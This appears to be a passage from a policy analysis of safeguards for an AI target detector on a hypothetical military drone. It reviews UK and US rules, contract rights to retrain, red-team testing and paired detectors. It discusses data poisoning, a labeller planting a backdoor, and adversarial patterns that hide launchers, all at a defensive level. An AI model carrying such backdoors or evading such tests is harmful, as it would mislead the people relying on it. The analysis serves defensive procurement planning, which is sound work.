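A ministry can order its analysts to keep practising without the detector. It can also write protections into the contract, such as records of the training data, tests by a team paid to attack the model, and the right to retrain it. Britain and the United States already require some of these measures and recommend others. But a supplier doesn't have to follow a rule written for officials until that rule is in its contract.

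### The 2020 recommendations and what followed

CSER recommended to Parliament that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) assess systemic risks better when buying equipment and make clear which senior officials answer for mistakes in procurement. It also recommended flexible standards that could follow international ones, and a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in line with those of Britain's allies.

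The UK Ministry of Defence's main rules on the subject are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. They partly meet the first three recommendations, but they don't cite the Cambridge evidence, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

To address systemic risk, project teams must consider "cascaded failures" between connected systems, as when a drone's false report misleads a headquarters. Common-mode failures are harder for them to catch, because a team examining one project may not know that others use the same foundation model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that suppliers of larger systems disclose which foundation models those systems contain.

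Each main branch of the MOD must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes these officers' work. Each branch's board must also send a senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance. CSER wanted officials to have a personal incentive to prevent errors, but JSP 936 sets out no consequences for an assurance that proves wrong. Responsibility also moves when a system passes from developers to users. If officers changed post every three years, about eight people in turn would be responsible for the drone between 2027 and 2050.

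The MOD came closest to following CSER's advice on flexible standards. It promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, and developers must check the latest civil and military standards.

The UK government refused a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) argued that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems. The government feared that such a treaty could ban a weapon because of its capabilities, whatever controls the armed forces placed on it. A definition would have been little help with the drone anyway, because it only reports what it detects.

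### What is compulsory in JSP 936

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that teams ought to follow as far as possible.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Document the origin of all training and test data | Collect verification data separately where possible |
| Attacks | Analyse how an enemy could poison the data or mislead the model, and add safeguards | Leave attackers as few openings as is practicable |
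| Updates | Test both old and new behaviour | |
| Contracts | Make suppliers show competence and justify third-party software | Consider access to data, algorithms and models, and settle who owns them |
| Failure | Check behaviour outside the approved conditions | Identify other sources of information for operators who get advice from AI |

Even the compulsory requirements leave some leeway. The MOD's cover note calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools it depends on don't exist yet. Teams that can't comply are expected to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. It also requires an analysis of possible attacks, but doesn't expressly require an independent team to carry out any of them.

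### Records and tests before delivery

For the drone, a good record would show who took and labelled each picture, and when. It would also hold a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If investigators later found that one labeller worked for the enemy, the maker could remove the 8,000 pictures that person had labelled and retrain. Without a record, the maker would have to distrust the whole collection.

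Records protect mainly against data poisoning, and they help more with recovery than with prevention. The fingerprint reveals changes made after the record began, but it can't show that the labeller was honest. The paperwork costs money, but the bigger drawback may be that a strict buyer has to give up some models. Khlaaf and colleagues found that nobody can supply a full record for commercial foundation models. JSP 936 requires documented origins for all training data, including third-party data, but it also accepts commercial and open-source components if the supplier makes "compelling arguments" for them. A buyer who took the first rule literally would reject most foundation models, but the second gives the buyer grounds to accept them.

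Independent attack tests reduce the risk from adversarial inputs and may also find crude backdoors. The failed defences against prompt injection are strong evidence that a supplier's own tests aren't enough. An independent team that finds nothing may not have looked hard enough, so the ministry should use these tests to find faults, not to show that a system is secure.

Such tests are expensive. Two contracts in DARPA's SABER programme are worth about $4 million each, though they pay for research as well as testing. Britain has a cheaper shared option, the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under adversarial conditions before the MOD buys them. According to CSIS, the arena is not yet permanent, and there is no set process for using its results in the checks made after delivery.

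*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising this evidence around explicit claims about a system. One claim might be that the detector finds 95% of launchers under nets, supported by data records and test reports. This would make gaps in the evidence easier to see, but someone would still have to run the tests to fill them.

### Rights to retrain, repair deadlines and replacement

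If the drone's maker closes in 2032, the ministry will need the weights, the labelled pictures, the test sets and the settings used in training. CSIS found that these items aren't covered by the MOD's standard contract conditions, which were built around patents, designs and technical documents. CSIS recommends leaving copies with a neutral third party (escrow) so that the MOD can recover them if a supplier fails or refuses access. It also recommends that contracts name a successor and set a minimum notice period before a supplier can withdraw or change its service.

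These rights reduce dependence on one supplier and can speed up repairs. Suppliers will probably charge more for them. A deposit may turn out to be missing a file when the ministry needs it, so it would be sensible to have another company rebuild the detector from the deposit before accepting the first drone.

American lawmakers are considering similar rights. In July, the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act both contained right-to-repair provisions, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Both drafts would also make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights generally let the government share a supplier's technical data with other contractors for government work.

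A maximum repair time is meant to shorten the period in which an enemy can use an attack. A deadline that binds only the maker wouldn't achieve much, because retraining takes one of the 18 months in the drone's hypothetical repair. CSIS suggests that contracts state in advance what triggers retraining and who decides, and that routine updates get a faster route through requalification. If these changes removed the two months of contract talks and cut requalification from six months to two, the repair would take 12 months, and the exposed share in the earlier calculation would fall from 13% to about 9%.

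A supplier facing a penalty may rush out a weak repair, so the contract should define success as passing a test on new pictures that contain several versions of the enemy's pattern. CSIS counts retraining on fresh pictures from the same kind of operation as routine, so it would take the faster route, with lighter checks. That would help an enemy who had poisoned those pictures.

Replaceable models would let the ministry swap a broken detector for another company's. The drone's designers would have to use a standard format for the detector's input images and output boxes, and leave some computing power spare. CSIS also wants suppliers to provide export tools and the documents needed to run a model elsewhere. The Pentagon's struggle to stop using Claude shows how much a buyer can depend on one model, but Claude is a chatbot, so its case is weak evidence of how easily an aircraft could change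 detectors.

### A second detector, a second sensor and a practised fallback

Using two detectors on the same pictures could protect the drone against an attack that fools only one of them. How well this works depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose each finds 95% of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of other objects, and that their mistakes are independent. In the town with 100 military vehicles among 100,000 objects, the results would be:

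| Rule | Vehicles found | False alarms | Vehicles found if an attack blinds one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector only | 95 | 1,998 | 0 |
| A box if either detector sees a vehicle | Nearly 100 | 3,956 | 95 |
| A box only if both agree | 90 | 40 | 0 |

Analysts tired of false alarms would prefer the last rule, but it lets an enemy hide everything by beating the weaker detector. The middle rule gives real protection but produces twice as many false alarms. Real detectors would also make some of the same mistakes as each other, as did the language models that Kim and colleagues compared.

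A second supplier gives spies a second way in. If each supplier has a 5% chance of being infiltrated, the chance that spies get into at least one is 9.75%, and the chance that they get into both is 0.25%. Under the middle rule, spies in only one company couldn't hide launchers but could fill the screen with false boxes. The ministry would be accepting a higher risk of disruption in return for a much lower risk that launchers are hidden.

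Adding radar or a thermal camera would help because a pattern designed to fool an ordinary camera may not affect it. It would also add weight, power use and another model to test. The enemy might still defeat both sensors, for example by combining the pattern with metal reflectors that confuse the radar.

Practising without the detector helps whatever the cause of the failure, including jamming or a supplier's refusal to cooperate. Twenty analysts each practising one day a month would use 240 working days a year, slightly more than one analyst's full time. Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiment supports the need for practice but doesn't measure how well it works. The MOD calls training on the return to older methods "essential", but its definitions of "must" and "should" don't cover that word. However much analysts practise, a fleet of drones may send back more video than they could watch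 unaided.

### Duties and advice in the United States

American rules on the security of military AI are at very different stages.

| Measure | Force | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to AI cybersecurity risk, July 2025 | Advice | In use |
| Section 1512 of the 2026 defence act: security policy for all Pentagon AI | Binding on the Pentagon | Policy due June 2026, report to Congress due 31 August |
| Section 1513: security framework, then contract rules | Binding on the Pentagon, and on suppliers once in contracts | No deadline for either, only for a progress update |
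| Section 1533: team and framework for assessing models | Binding on the Pentagon | Team due June 2026, framework due June 2027 |
| Presidential memorandum on AI and national security | Binding on agencies | Signed June 2026 |
| Senate bill on reporting by AI contractors | None yet | Introduced in 2026 |

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) matches known attacks with possible safeguards. Its users choose which safeguards are appropriate and feasible, and it doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation. The separate duty to assess and authorise every system still applies. In September 2026 the Pentagon made the guide's requirements compulsory for AI tools used in proprietary software development, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule covers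 AI that helps programmers write code, so it would not apply to a detector just because it is on a drone.

The yearly defence act, the NDAA, created stronger duties. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy covering tampering, prompt injection, theft of models and attacks through suppliers. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon still owed Congress the accompanying report. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the dates for the assessment team and its framework, which must include testing procedures and security requirements.

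*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters most for a purchase like the drone, because it requires the Pentagon to put security rules into suppliers' contracts. It covers weights and training data, and lists data poisoning among the risks. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, its cybersecurity certification for contractors. But on 3 September 2026 the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove CMMC's third-party assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Section 1513 and basic cybersecurity duties remain, but the most obvious way to check that suppliers follow the new rules is on hold.

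Two other sections of the act have more direct effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), one bans AI from companies such as DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with some exceptions. The other bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first gives Congress a formal certification.

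The memorandum that President Trump signed in June requires contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Such a clause could delay repairs if only the maker can modify the detector. The maker could send new weights for the government to install, but the government would then need staff who can test them.

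The Senate bill would speed up warnings by giving large AI contractors 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights and seven days to report a serious vulnerability (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, so a small company that made only the drone's detector might be exempt.

Similar deadlines already exist elsewhere. Since 19 October 2026, a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, has required suppliers of language models to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The Pentagon has drafted contract terms that give suppliers 15 business days to respond when a language model breaks its rules on "unbiased" AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD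 Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Officials could set a similar deadline for a detector's supplier, starting when operators report a missed launcher.

### The drone with every measure in place

Suppose the ministry adopts all of these measures for the drone. Each weakness shrinks, but none disappears.

| Weakness | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns that hide launchers | Testers find some before delivery, and repairs take less time | New patterns, and misses that nobody notices |
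| Snow, or a new enemy vehicle | The ministry can retrain on its own pictures | The first weeks of a war, before it has those pictures |
| A backdoor | Records narrow the search for the culprit | A trusted labeller's work, until somebody spots the trigger |
| Opacity | Better evidence about the conditions tested | No reliable explanation of a new failure |
| A supplier that closes or refuses | Another company can take over | Months of learning and retesting |
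| A model shared with allies | A second sensor may still work | Allies who didn't buy one |

If the ministry could afford only two measures, the best choices would probably be practice without the detector and the right to retrain it. Practice limits the damage from failures nobody foresaw, and the right to retrain helps keep a known failure from lasting for years.

Neither solves the problem of silent misses. JSP 936 requires users to monitor a model's performance "at an appropriate rate" but does not specify the rate, so the ministry would have to set one. Suppose one unmarked picture in 2,000 contains a launcher that the detector missed, and analysts check 500 random unmarked pictures a day. If they recognise every launcher they see, they have a 22% chance of finding at least one missed launcher in a day and an 83% chance in a week. One miss would prove little, since the detector normally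 misses 5% of vehicles, but several in a week would be a reason to investigate.

### Delay, small firms and measures that conflict

Critics of such requirements worry most about delay. In April 2026 the MOD opened a route meant to award contracts for software and AI in three months. The earlier average for contracts worth more than £20 million was 6.5 years, according to CSIS. Three months of attack tests before signing would double the time on the new route, a serious delay for a planning tool that will be out of date in a year. The drone takes five years from order to first use, so the same tests could run alongside other work.

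The objection about small firms is also strong. The Pentagon cited estimates that a CMMC certification with a third-party assessment costs a small business $593,800, or about 12% of annual sales for a company that sells $5 million a year. The Pentagon used the figure to justify its pause, so it had a reason to stress the cost. However, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that 78.2% of contractors in a 2026 survey already had certification or were still working towards it. Redspin, which ran the survey, carries out CMMC assessments. Neither figure measures the cost of securing a model, because CMMC covers a contractor's general cybersecurity.

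Paperwork may also give little protection. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said of the CMMC review that compliance "doesn't equal security". A ministry could keep more small firms in the market by matching its demands to the risk, as section 1513 already requires, and by paying for the attack tests itself. CSIS warns that some small firms depend on keeping their intellectual property, so the ministry could also ask for a licence to retrain a model instead of ownership.

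Losing small firms would weaken security too. The MOD's ten largest suppliers already receive 39% of its procurement budget, and a ministry can't buy two independent detectors if only one company is left to sell them.

Several measures also create extra copies of the weights, for the testers, the escrow agent and the ministry. If each holder had a 2% chance per year of losing its copy to a spy, the annual chance of at least one theft would rise from 2% with one holder to nearly 8% with four. The ministry could limit this risk by making the testers work on its own premises.

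Finally, most of these rights are useful only to a buyer with skilled staff. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that when the US military licenses systems such as Maven, it has less reason to learn to manage their risks. CSER warned of a similar skills gap in Britain in 2020, and CSIS still sees one, despite new training for procurement officers. A ministry that owned the weights, the pictures and the right to retrain would still need the maker to retrain the model if none of its own staff could.
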